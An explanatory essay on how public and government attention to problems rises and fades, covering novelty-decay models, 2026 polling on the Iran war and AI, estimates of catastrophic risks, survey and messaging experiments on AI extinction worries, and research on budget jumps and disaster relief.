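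A problem can also be at different stages in different arenas. Courts may still be hearing claims over a dangerous building material twenty years after newspapers stop covering it. New technology can remove one limit on attention and leave the others in place. A news website has no page limit, but its publisher still has a limited number of reporters, and its readers have no more time than before.

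### How quickly novelty wears off

The best-known measurement of fading attention comes from Digg, a website whose users voted for news stories. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, tracked the votes for 1,110 stories minute by minute after they reached the front page. In their model, a story with N votes gains more because the people who know about it pass it on:

N_t = (1 + r_t X_t) N_{t−1}

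Here t is the number of minutes a story has been on the front page, and X_t is the random fraction by which a fresh story's votes would grow in that minute. The novelty factor r_t starts at 1 and falls towards 0. If a story has 1,000 votes and X_t is 2%, it gains 20 votes in that minute if r_t is 1, but about two if r_t is 0.11.

Because the growth compounds, luck in the first few minutes matters a lot. Wu and Huberman fitted a distribution to the front-page stories of 2006, in which the typical story finished with about 700 votes and one in 40 got more than 2,500.

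Wu and Huberman found that r was roughly proportional to e^(−0.4t^0.4). This is a "stretched" exponential, in which each halving takes longer than the one before, rather than the same time as in an ordinary exponential. The formula reaches half its starting value after about 4 minutes, a quarter after 22 and an eighth after 62. The 69-minute half-life they report is instead the time by which a story has used up half of all the novelty it will ever have, or half the area under the curve.

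The website's design partly explains the 69 minutes. Newer stories pushed older ones off the front page after an hour or two, so a story lost its visibility and novelty at about the same time. Wu and Huberman acknowledge both causes, but their factor r combines them.

### A fast decline and a slow one

Over years instead of hours, attention seems to fall quickly and then level off. Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed in 2019 that it has two sources, which are conversation (u) and records such as books and articles (v). Conversation dies away at a rate p and turns into records at a rate f, and attention to the records fades at a slower rate q:

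du/dt = −(p + f)u

dv/dt = fu − qv

If attention starts at 1 and all of it comes from conversation, the total after t years is

S(t) = [(p − q)e^(−(p+f)t) + f e^(−qt)] / (p + f − q)

With the invented values p = 0.7, f = 0.1 and q = 0.05 a year, S(t) is about 0.87e^(−0.8t) + 0.13e^(−0.05t). The half-life of each part is ln 2 divided by its rate, which is 0.69/0.8 years, or about 10 months, for the fast part and 0.69/0.05, or about 14 years, for the slow one. Total attention halves in just over a year, but 12% is left after five years and 8% after ten. A single exponential that halved in the same time would leave about 0.1% after ten years.

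The model fitted citations of scientific papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and athletes, better than the competing single-curve models did. The conversational phase lasted less than six years for songs and 20 to 30 years for athletes.

A good fit doesn't establish that conversation and records cause the pattern, though. *How to Understand Common Patterns in Big Data* (2019) uses Candia and colleagues' result to show how hard it is to infer a process from a simple pattern. A mixture of many casual fans and a few devoted ones would produce the same two-speed curve. The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) used daily Wikipedia views of five kinds of events and fitted an exponential decline followed by a power law, in which the decline keeps slowing. It also found small rises in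 views after about 365 days, presumably because people look events up on their anniversaries.

All these curves describe attention to something that has already happened or been published. A curve fitted to songs may be a poor forecast of attention to an ongoing problem, such as a famine, because the problem can still get worse.

### Faster turnover

Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues found in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019) that topics now come and go more quickly. Across about 43 billion tweets, a hashtag stayed among the 50 most used for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags peaked as high as before, but rose and fell more steeply.

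Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain this with a model of topics competing for a fixed amount of attention. A topic grows because people imitate each other, slows down as they tire of it, and shrinks as fresher topics take over. In the simplest version, which has only one topic, the height of the peak depends on the rate at which people produce content divided by the rate at which they consume it. How long the topic lasts depends on the rates themselves. If both rates rise by half, the topic peaks at the same height but lasts only two thirds as long, which is close to what happened on Twitter.

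They found similar changes in Google searches, Reddit comments, cinema tickets and a century of books, but almost none in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations, perhaps because people who are looking something up are less affected by what is popular. It isn't clear how far the result applies to public problems, since a single problem can produce one hashtag after another. Maxwell McCombs and Jian-Hua Zhu studied problems themselves in 1995, using forty years of Gallup answers. They found that problems replaced each other faster over that period, while the number the public could keep in mind at once hardly changed.

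### The Iran war in two polls

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and two polls have since asked Americans open questions about their priorities. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) gives monthly results for all adults. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) reports online surveys of 2,000 registered voters, with software sorting the answers. The account of the war here relies mainly on Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

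| 2026 | Gallup: war in the Middle East | Napolitan: Iran, foreign policy or war | Course of the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | under 0.5% | | Gallup finished polling before the first strikes |
| March | 5% | 29% | Heavy fighting |
| April | 8% | 31% | Two-week truce agreed on 8 April |
| May | 5% | 24% | Ceasefire |
| June | 4% | | Memorandum of understanding |
| July | 3% | | Fighting resumes |
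| August | 5% | | Talks stall |
| September | 7% | | No settlement |

Gallup gives a margin of error of ±4 percentage points for its 1,200 interviews, but that applies to results near 50%, and the margin is smaller for rare answers. For a result p from n interviews, it is roughly 1.4 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where 1.4 is the adjustment for weighting implied by the ±4. That gives ±2.2 points for April's 8% and ±1.4 for July's 3%. The fall of 5 points between them has a margin of ±2.6, so it was real. The rise of 4 points between July and September was probably real too, but the change from 3% to 5% between July and August could easily be chance.

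In September, 7% of Americans named the war, although the first four of those months alone looked like another case of fading novelty. The share had fallen from 8% to 3% in three months, a half-life of about two months, and at that rate it would have been 1.6% in September.

The fighting explains the pattern better than boredom does. Mentions fell during the truce and negotiations, and recovered after the truce failed. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Gallup's lowest reading came from interviews between 1 and 19 July, and by 9 July the United States had already carried out a second round of strikes in retaliation for Iranian attacks on commercial ships (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). People may take a few weeks to change their answers, or the first week of interviews may have held the figure down. September is harder to explain. Late that month,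 President Trump reportedly decided against striking Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen for the time being (Ha, *Iran Update, September 21, 2026*, 2026). The US and Iranian governments were still in contact about ending the war in early November (The Irish Times, *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue*, 2026).

Both polls show attention falling between April and May, but at very different levels. In April, Napolitan News Service counted 31% and Gallup counted 8%. Much of the gap comes from the categories, since Napolitan's total includes everyone who mentioned foreign policy. Its figure for Iran alone was 15%. Gallup put another 5% under wars in general, which would bring its total to at most 13%.

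Some of the attention also moved to the war's effects. In April, 13% of Americans told Gallup that energy costs were their most important *financial* problem, the highest share since 2008 according to Semafor's *Americans' concerns about energy prices spike, poll finds* (2026). When Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, mentions of fuel prices rose from under 0.5% in February to 4% in May, and were at 4% again in September. Downs had noticed that parts of an old problem can become attached to a new one. Gallup counts a complaint about petrol prices as an economic concern, though the person making it may be thinking about Iran.

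### Does one problem gain at another's expense?

Problems' shares of attention add up to 1, so when one problem's share rises, the others' combined share must fall. Jian-Hua Zhu's 1992 zero-sum theory of agenda-setting goes further. It treats the public agenda as having a fixed capacity, so that each issue wins people over from its rivals with the help of news coverage. Zhu found support for the theory in polls and coverage of the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession of the early 1990s.

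The theory that problems gain attention at each other's expense could be wrong in two ways. The total amount of attention may grow, as when a war makes people watch an extra hour of news a day. The attention a problem gains may also come from entertainment or sport instead of from other problems.

The Iran war offers some support for the idea that attention to one problem crowds out attention to others. When the war began, the share of voters naming the economy fell by 6 points in a week. Between April and May, the share naming Iran, foreign policy or war fell by 7 points, and Napolitan News Service found that the share naming the economy rose by 8.

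In Gallup's polls, by contrast, economic answers rose by 7 points between February and March, at the start of the war, and immigration answers fell by 6. The results probably differ because Napolitan interviewed people within a week of the first strikes, while Gallup's interviews ran until 18 March, by which time some people were already naming fuel prices. The same war can draw attention away from the economy at first and then back to it. The war may also have crowded out immigration, or news of the January killings may have been fading anyway.

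Polls can detect crowding out only among problems that many people name. Suppose a new war takes 5% of everyone's attention, and every other problem loses in proportion. A problem that 28% of people named drops by 1.4 points. One that 1% named, such as the environment in July, drops by 0.05 points, which a pollster could detect only by interviewing several hundred thousand people each time. A problem that few people name may lose only a handful of newspaper stories a year, but those were possibly the only ones it had.

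### Worry during the pandemic

Some psychologists have suggested that worry, like attention, is limited. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which Elke Weber applied to climate change, becoming more worried about one danger makes people less worried about others. Consistent with this, an early study found that as Argentine farmers became more concerned about the weather, they became less concerned about politics, although the political situation had not improved.

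COVID-19 was a much larger test, because it frightened almost everyone at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh counted tweets and found that people posted less about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. People also posted less about it in 2020 and 2021 than before the pandemic, even though more people were using Twitter every day.

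Smirnov and Hsieh took their result as support for the finite pool of worry, but tweets measure attention, and someone can stop posting about a danger without becoming less worried about it. Matthew Sisco and colleagues measured attention and worry separately, using surveys and Twitter data. Attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. People who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate as well.

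These findings make sense if time limits attention but not worry. Someone who spends an evening reading about infection rates can't also spend it reading about sea levels, but can still rate both as very worrying in a survey. However, the pandemic was an unusual shock, and the studies were about climate change, on which many people already had firm views. Worry about a less familiar danger might be easier to displace.

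### Headlines about AI and extinction

The same dispute has arisen within a single subject, AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Other critics have also complained that warnings about human extinction distract from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they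 would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

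In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the *impact* of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Overall, the evidence is against a large distraction effect on these ratings, though reading about extinction may still make present harms seem slightly less serious.

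*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes made the more limited claim that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

The more limited claim is right because the experiments measured concern, while the critics were also complaining about newspaper space and politicians' time. Participants can rate their concern about extinction and biased hiring software at 8 out of 10 each, just as Gallup's respondents can worry a great deal about all 16 issues on its list. Participants also saw extra headlines without losing any, whereas a real newspaper that runs five stories about extinction has to add pages or leave something out.

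Suppose a newspaper prints ten stories a month about AI, eight on present harms, such as biased software, and two on extinction. After a famous scientist warns about extinction, it prints four on present harms and six on extinction. Coverage of present harms has halved, but readers might be as concerned about them as before. Alternatively, the warning might make editors more interested in AI generally, so that they print eight stories on each. The six extra stories would then replace stories about something else, such as farming, and coverage of present harms would not fall. A survey of people's concern about AI would produce the same result in both cases.

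Researchers could tell the cases apart by counting stories about present harms before and after a burst of warnings, and comparing the change with coverage of similar subjects that the warnings did not touch. They could do the same with days of legislative hearings. A committee that has 40 hearing days a year and spends 10 on extinction has 30 left for everything else. But its members may also use the new interest in AI to schedule a hearing on biased software that they would not otherwise have held.

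## Whether attention to catastrophic risks matches the stakes

Human extinction through AI is one of several catastrophic risks, events that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently damage its prospects. Others include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. None of these five has happened on that scale in recorded history, so news coverage of them can't be compared with death counts, as it can for homicide and heart disease. It can only be compared with estimates of the risk, which differ enormously.

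### The probability decides the verdict

Suppose a risk has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people. Its expected toll is 820,000 deaths a year. If attention should be proportional to expected deaths, this risk would deserve over a third more attention than malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected toll is 82,000, about a seventh of malaria's.

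Suppose newspapers cover the two problems equally. That coverage would be proportionate if the yearly chance of the catastrophe were about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. If the chance were 0.1%, newspapers would be neglecting the catastrophe relative to malaria, and if it were 0.01%, they would be giving it about seven times its share. Even a perfect count of stories therefore can't show whether the catastrophe gets too much or too little attention without an estimate of its probability.

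Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. The chance of getting through a century without the catastrophe is 90% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%. Such a century would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

### Five risks compared

The most useful common set of estimates comes from a 2022 tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. Specialists in these risks and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The table gives their median answers. The figures in the last column assume that the chance is spread evenly over 78 years and that exactly a tenth of 8.2 billion people would die.

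| Risk | Specialists | Superforecasters | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 220,000 to 1.3 million |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 420,000 to 840,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 0.8% | 84,000 to 320,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters, excluding disease | 0.09% | 0.05% | 5,300 to 9,500 |

For AI, the specialists' estimate works out to 0.15% a year, which is above the break-even point, and the superforecasters' to 0.03%, which is below it. The two groups spent months reading each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

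The expected death toll also depends on the assumed severity. The specialists gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.4%. Counting extinction as 8.2 billion deaths raises AI's expected toll from 1.3 million to about 4.1 million deaths a year on the specialists' forecasts, and from 220,000 to about 580,000 on the superforecasters'. The last figure is close to malaria's annual toll.

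There are reasons to distrust both groups. About four in ten of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement already worried about these risks. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one. The specialists did only a little better, at 8.6%. People who didn't foresee this progress may also have misjudged the danger, although a system can be very good at mathematics without being dangerous.

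Climate change is hard to fit into the same table because much of its harm arrives gradually. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that high emissions would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100, about a million a year, without any single catastrophe. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had studied the worst outcomes far too little. So a problem can get plenty of attention overall while its most extreme version gets hardly any.

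Asteroids are the clearest case of a risk that specialists have already reduced. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years. If each impact killed a tenth of humanity, the average would be about 1,600 expected deaths a year. But astronomers have found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids of this size, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The ones they haven't found account for fewer than 200 expected deaths a year.

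Few people name any of these dangers unprompted. In September 2026, 1% of Americans told Gallup that the environment, pollution or climate change was the country's most important problem, and another 1% named technology. Less than 0.5% named diseases. Gallup's list of answers has no category for nuclear war or asteroids, though some of the 9% who named a war may have had nuclear weapons in mind. In April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was already under way, about 45% named the coronavirus.

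News coverage is the hardest thing to compare because keyword searches return many stories that aren't about catastrophic risks. A search for "nuclear" finds stories about power stations, and a search for "climate" finds stories about heatwaves. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) searched 12 news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. Only 8,924 were mainly about AI, and far fewer would have been about AI killing a tenth of humanity.

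Spending is also a difficult measure of attention, because people disagree about which spending makes the world safer. Nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Supporters of deterrence would count that as prevention, while the campaign considers it part of the danger. The Climate Policy Initiative counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023, mostly for things like clean energy and transport, which limit warming in general as well as making extreme warming less likely.

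Efforts to reduce the risks from engineered pandemics and AI look much worse funded. Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that the body responsible for the international ban on biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. But national biodefence programmes spend far more. 80,000 Hours put spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020. It must be much higher now, but it would have to be 400 times the 2020 figure to reach 1% of the $2 trillion that the world is projected to spend on AI in 2026 (GZERO Media, 2026).

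### Are people worried about AI or not?

AI is one of the public's greatest worries in some polls and hardly a worry in others. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the research centre AP-NORC on what the government's priorities for AI should be. GZERO Media describes a survey in which the firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests which messages win support for Democrats, ranks 39 issues by importance.

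| Poll | What people judged | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | The country's most important problem, in their own words | 1% named technology |
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | The importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| Public First, June 2026 | Top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third included AI |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern about a threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
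| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

These results are compatible because the polls measured different things. Gallup's question measures salience, while Quinnipiac's measures concern, which can be high for many problems at once. Public First's question falls between the two because people could include AI alongside other concerns. It also asked about the next five years, and in the experiment by Yeager and colleagues, people asked about the future named problems that people asked about "today" did not.

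In Blue Rose Research's figures for March 2026, 52% of voters were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that this would happen *because of AI*. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, since anyone who loses a job because of AI has lost a job. The gap is small, but it suggests that mentioning AI creates some of the concern that a poll records.

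In every month from January to September 2026, no more than 1% of Gallup's respondents gave an answer in its technology category. The share was under 0.5% in most months up to July, and the rise to 1% in August and September could easily be chance. Gallup may also have counted some worries about AI under unemployment, but only 1% gave that answer in September, so those worries could add little to the share.

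Other polls do show growing concern. Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, although an issue ranked 29th has a lot of room to rise. The share of workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In AP-NORC's poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

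AI still wasn't a top priority for voters before the midterm elections. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026). But data centres may bring AI into local politics. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that 61% of voters disliked officials who supported building data centres nearby, while 8% liked such officials.

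The 73% figure is a poor measure of how many people fear an AI takeover in particular, because people can worry about AI without worrying about losing control of it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

### Why a disaster without precedent is easy to neglect

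In 2016 the law professor Jonathan Wiener described a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect disasters so rare that nobody has experienced them. The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture that they all use every day. People don't think of these rare disasters because they have no memory of them, and the enormous death tolls leave people numb. The threat of punishment also fails, because after a large enough disaster there may be no court left to hold anyone responsible.

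People learn from ordinary disasters. After an air crash, investigators find the faulty part, reporters interview the families and regulators ground the other aircraft. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Near misses can partly make up for this. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people, but within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line for emergencies. But a near miss only helps if people notice it, and governments have an obvious motive to keep quiet about their own.

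Nuclear war is easier to imagine than an AI takeover because nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, use this to explain why the 1983 television film *The Day After* could move its audience, many of whom remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. They think films about killer robots, by contrast, make the danger from AI look like fiction. They also suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and underestimate exponential growth.

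Another reason for neglect is that most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction haven't been born. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how much this matters to people. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people agreed that extinction was the worst. But only 23% thought the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone was greater than the one between losing nobody and losing 80%.

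The share rose to about 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. Many people therefore value future generations once they think about them. But the 77% partly reflects the guarantee of a good future, which nobody can give in real life. People who focus on the immediate victims may also simply hold a different moral view.

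The case for spending more doesn't depend on counting future people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more prevention than governments pay for. At the earlier figure of a 0.1% risk each year of losing a tenth of the population, the expected toll is about 34,000 American deaths a year. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so cutting the risk by a hundredth would be worth about $4.4 billion a year to the United States. If the risk were 0.01%, it would be worth $440 million. The same cut would also protect the other 96% of humanity, but a government has little reason to count benefits to people who don't vote for it.

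Catastrophic risks evoke strong dread almost by definition, so people are likely to say they are very worried when an interviewer names one. But without examples to remind them, they are unlikely to think of it on their own. Polls on AI show this pattern.

### Would talking about jobs work better?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to stop leading with the risk of extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Like Gallup's open question, this method forces people to choose.

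Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. Weapons of mass destruction are also a large danger, so size alone can't fully explain why existential risk ranked so low. People may find it easier to picture a weapon than a loss of control.

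Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. One clumsy message can pull down a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Participants also chose between messages on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or called a politician. The focus groups give a reason to doubt that they would, because people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and seldom connected the issue with politics.

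Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people preferred, so a low score doesn't mean that warnings about extinction have no effect. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did change people's beliefs about AI.

The strategy also assumes that attention to one danger of AI will lead to action on another. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that reduce AI's risks more generally. This might work if the concern led to independent safety testing. But voters worried about jobs could be satisfied with unemployment benefits, and those worried about children could be satisfied with age limits for chatbots, neither of which would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

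### The case that extreme AI risk gets too much attention

Some researchers think AI catastrophe already gets more attention than it deserves. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats. In the summer of 2024, they asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use, 9.9% about misuse, 8.8% about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs.

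The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had a separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI does what people want and stays under their control, which had 4.0%. Advanced AI had 2.0%, unspecified worries about safety 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since one answer could count in up to three categories. That would be slightly more than malicious use, the largest single category. But some of these answers were probably about ordinary software making important decisions, so 12% is probably too high for catastrophic risks, while 3.4% may be too low.

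In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for most versions of the question, and between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

Both results can be true of the same people. Imagine 100 researchers who each think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90% chance that it will spread large amounts of misinformation during elections. All 100 might name misinformation as their greatest worry, in which case none would name existential risk. A 5% chance of losing 8.2 billion people is still 410 million expected deaths. O'Donovan and colleagues' question, like Gallup's, measures salience, so the small share of people who name a danger is weak evidence that it is unimportant.

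Their more serious objection is that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. There is good evidence that such numbers depend on how the question is asked. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction and got a median of a few per cent. When they gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell below one in a million. AI researchers have thought more about the question than the public, but their 5% median may still be partly due to the percentage scale.

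Neither survey is a random sample of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed answers from about 4% of them. Grace's survey had a response rate of about 15% and was run by an organisation focused on existential risk, which may have attracted people who share its concerns. Both surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. AI systems can now do far more than they could in 2024, and Ortutay and Sanders report that some leaders of the companies building them have called for a slowdown.

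The researchers' survey is good evidence that AI scientists have many worries besides extinction, and that a debate about extinction alone would misrepresent them. It doesn't show that extinction gets too much attention. To show that, critics would have to argue that the probability of extinction is very low. If it were one in a million over the next century, for example, AI extinction would cause about 82 expected deaths a year, and even occasional front-page stories would be too much attention.

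### How gloomy is AI news?

News about AI in North America concentrates on its dangers, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to identify the moral of each story, such as a warning about greed or a lesson about working together. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from the other regions.

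The gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for how negative the stories were. North American news was more negative in general. They estimate that 33% of its AI stories were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere, but its stories on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%.

The two models often chose different keywords for the morals, though people who checked a sample found most of the keywords relevant. The English-language press is also an odd source for studying China, where most people read the news in Chinese. "Caution" covered everything from ethics to regulation, so a story about a biased hiring program counted as much as one about extinction.

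Public opinion varies by country in a similar way. In Public First's survey, people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, while Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Gloomier news may have made North Americans more pessimistic. But GZERO Media also points to fears for office and entry-level jobs in rich countries and hopes of economic growth in poorer ones, which could produce the same pattern without any influence from the news.

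## When public attention changes what governments do

Dangers as large as AI or pandemics usually require government action. Governments, like the public, have limited attention, so they leave most problems to specialists most of the time.

### Long calms and sudden jumps

In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described the resulting pattern as "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. A small group of officials, legislators and companies can run a policy for years with only slight changes, as long as outsiders approve of it or ignore it. When outsiders take notice, they bring new complaints to courts and committees that the group doesn't control. Each success attracts more critics, so a policy can change completely in a few years after barely changing for twenty.

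American nuclear power is their best-known example. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated reactors, a single friendly committee of Congress oversaw it, and the press wrote mostly about progress. By the early 1970s critics had turned the discussion to safety and were taking their case to courts, state governments and other committees. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the original oversight committee in 1977. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, so orders had stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

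Budgets can show whether this pattern is general. An older theory, incrementalism, held that officials start from last year's figure and adjust it a little:

P_t = (1 + k)P_{t−1} + e_t

Here P_t is a programme's budget in year t, k is its normal rate of growth and e_t is the sum of that year's small adjustments. Sums of many independent influences tend to follow a bell curve, so the yearly percentage changes should too, with a peak at k, which was about 4% for the typical American programme.

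Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, examined yearly changes in categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. Compared with a bell curve, far more changes were tiny, fewer were moderate, and a handful were enormous. Some increases were so large that the raw figures had a standard deviation of 343 percentage points, while the bell curve Jones and Baumgartner drew for comparison had a standard deviation of 30. Other researchers have found the same pattern in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

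Jones and Baumgartner think the shape comes from how officials deal with far too much information. If officials gave every report and letter its proper weight, each decision would reflect a sum of many signals, and the changes would again follow a bell curve. The actual shape suggests that officials act on one or two signals and ignore the rest. For example, policymakers had plenty of information about problems in Iraqi prisons but treated the subject as irrelevant until photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib came out.

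Ignoring a problem delays the reaction and then makes it larger. Suppose the need for flood defences grows by 4% a year. A government that keeps up raises its budget by 4% every year. One that pays no attention until the tenth year leaves its budget unchanged for nine years and then raises it by 48%. Both then have the same budget, but the second government has underspent by a total of about twice its original yearly budget.

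The budget figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. If most programmes are steady and a few are erratic, putting them all in one chart would also produce a tall peak and long tails. Some of the jumps may be prompt reactions to sudden events, such as wars. *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* describes a 2020 paper in which Jones himself, with Matthias Fatke and Christian Breunig, urged caution about a related claim, that budget data follow a simple mathematical law called a power law. The figures also don't show whether *public* attention sets off the jumps.

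### Disasters that compete with the Olympics

To find out whether news coverage changes what a government does, researchers need coverage to vary for reasons unrelated to the problem. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), found such variation in coverage of foreign natural disasters. They studied 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The evening news on the main American networks covered about one in ten, and the US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five. Relief depends on one official, usually the ambassador, declaring a disaster.

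In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the ambassador did not declare a disaster. About a year earlier, a storm had killed 250 people in India when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the ambassador declared a disaster.

The worst disasters attract both news coverage and relief, so simply comparing disasters that were covered with those that weren't would be misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore measured competing news in two ways, by whether the Olympic Games were on and by the average number of minutes the networks gave to their top three items over the 40 days after the disaster. Neither measure was detectably related to how many people a disaster killed or affected.

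A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to get relief. Each extra minute that newscasts spent on their top three stories lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 1.6 points and its chance of relief by 1.2. If competing news affects relief only by keeping disasters off the air, about three quarters (1.2/1.6) of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief. Using both measures and adjusting for severity, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 points, give or take about 50.

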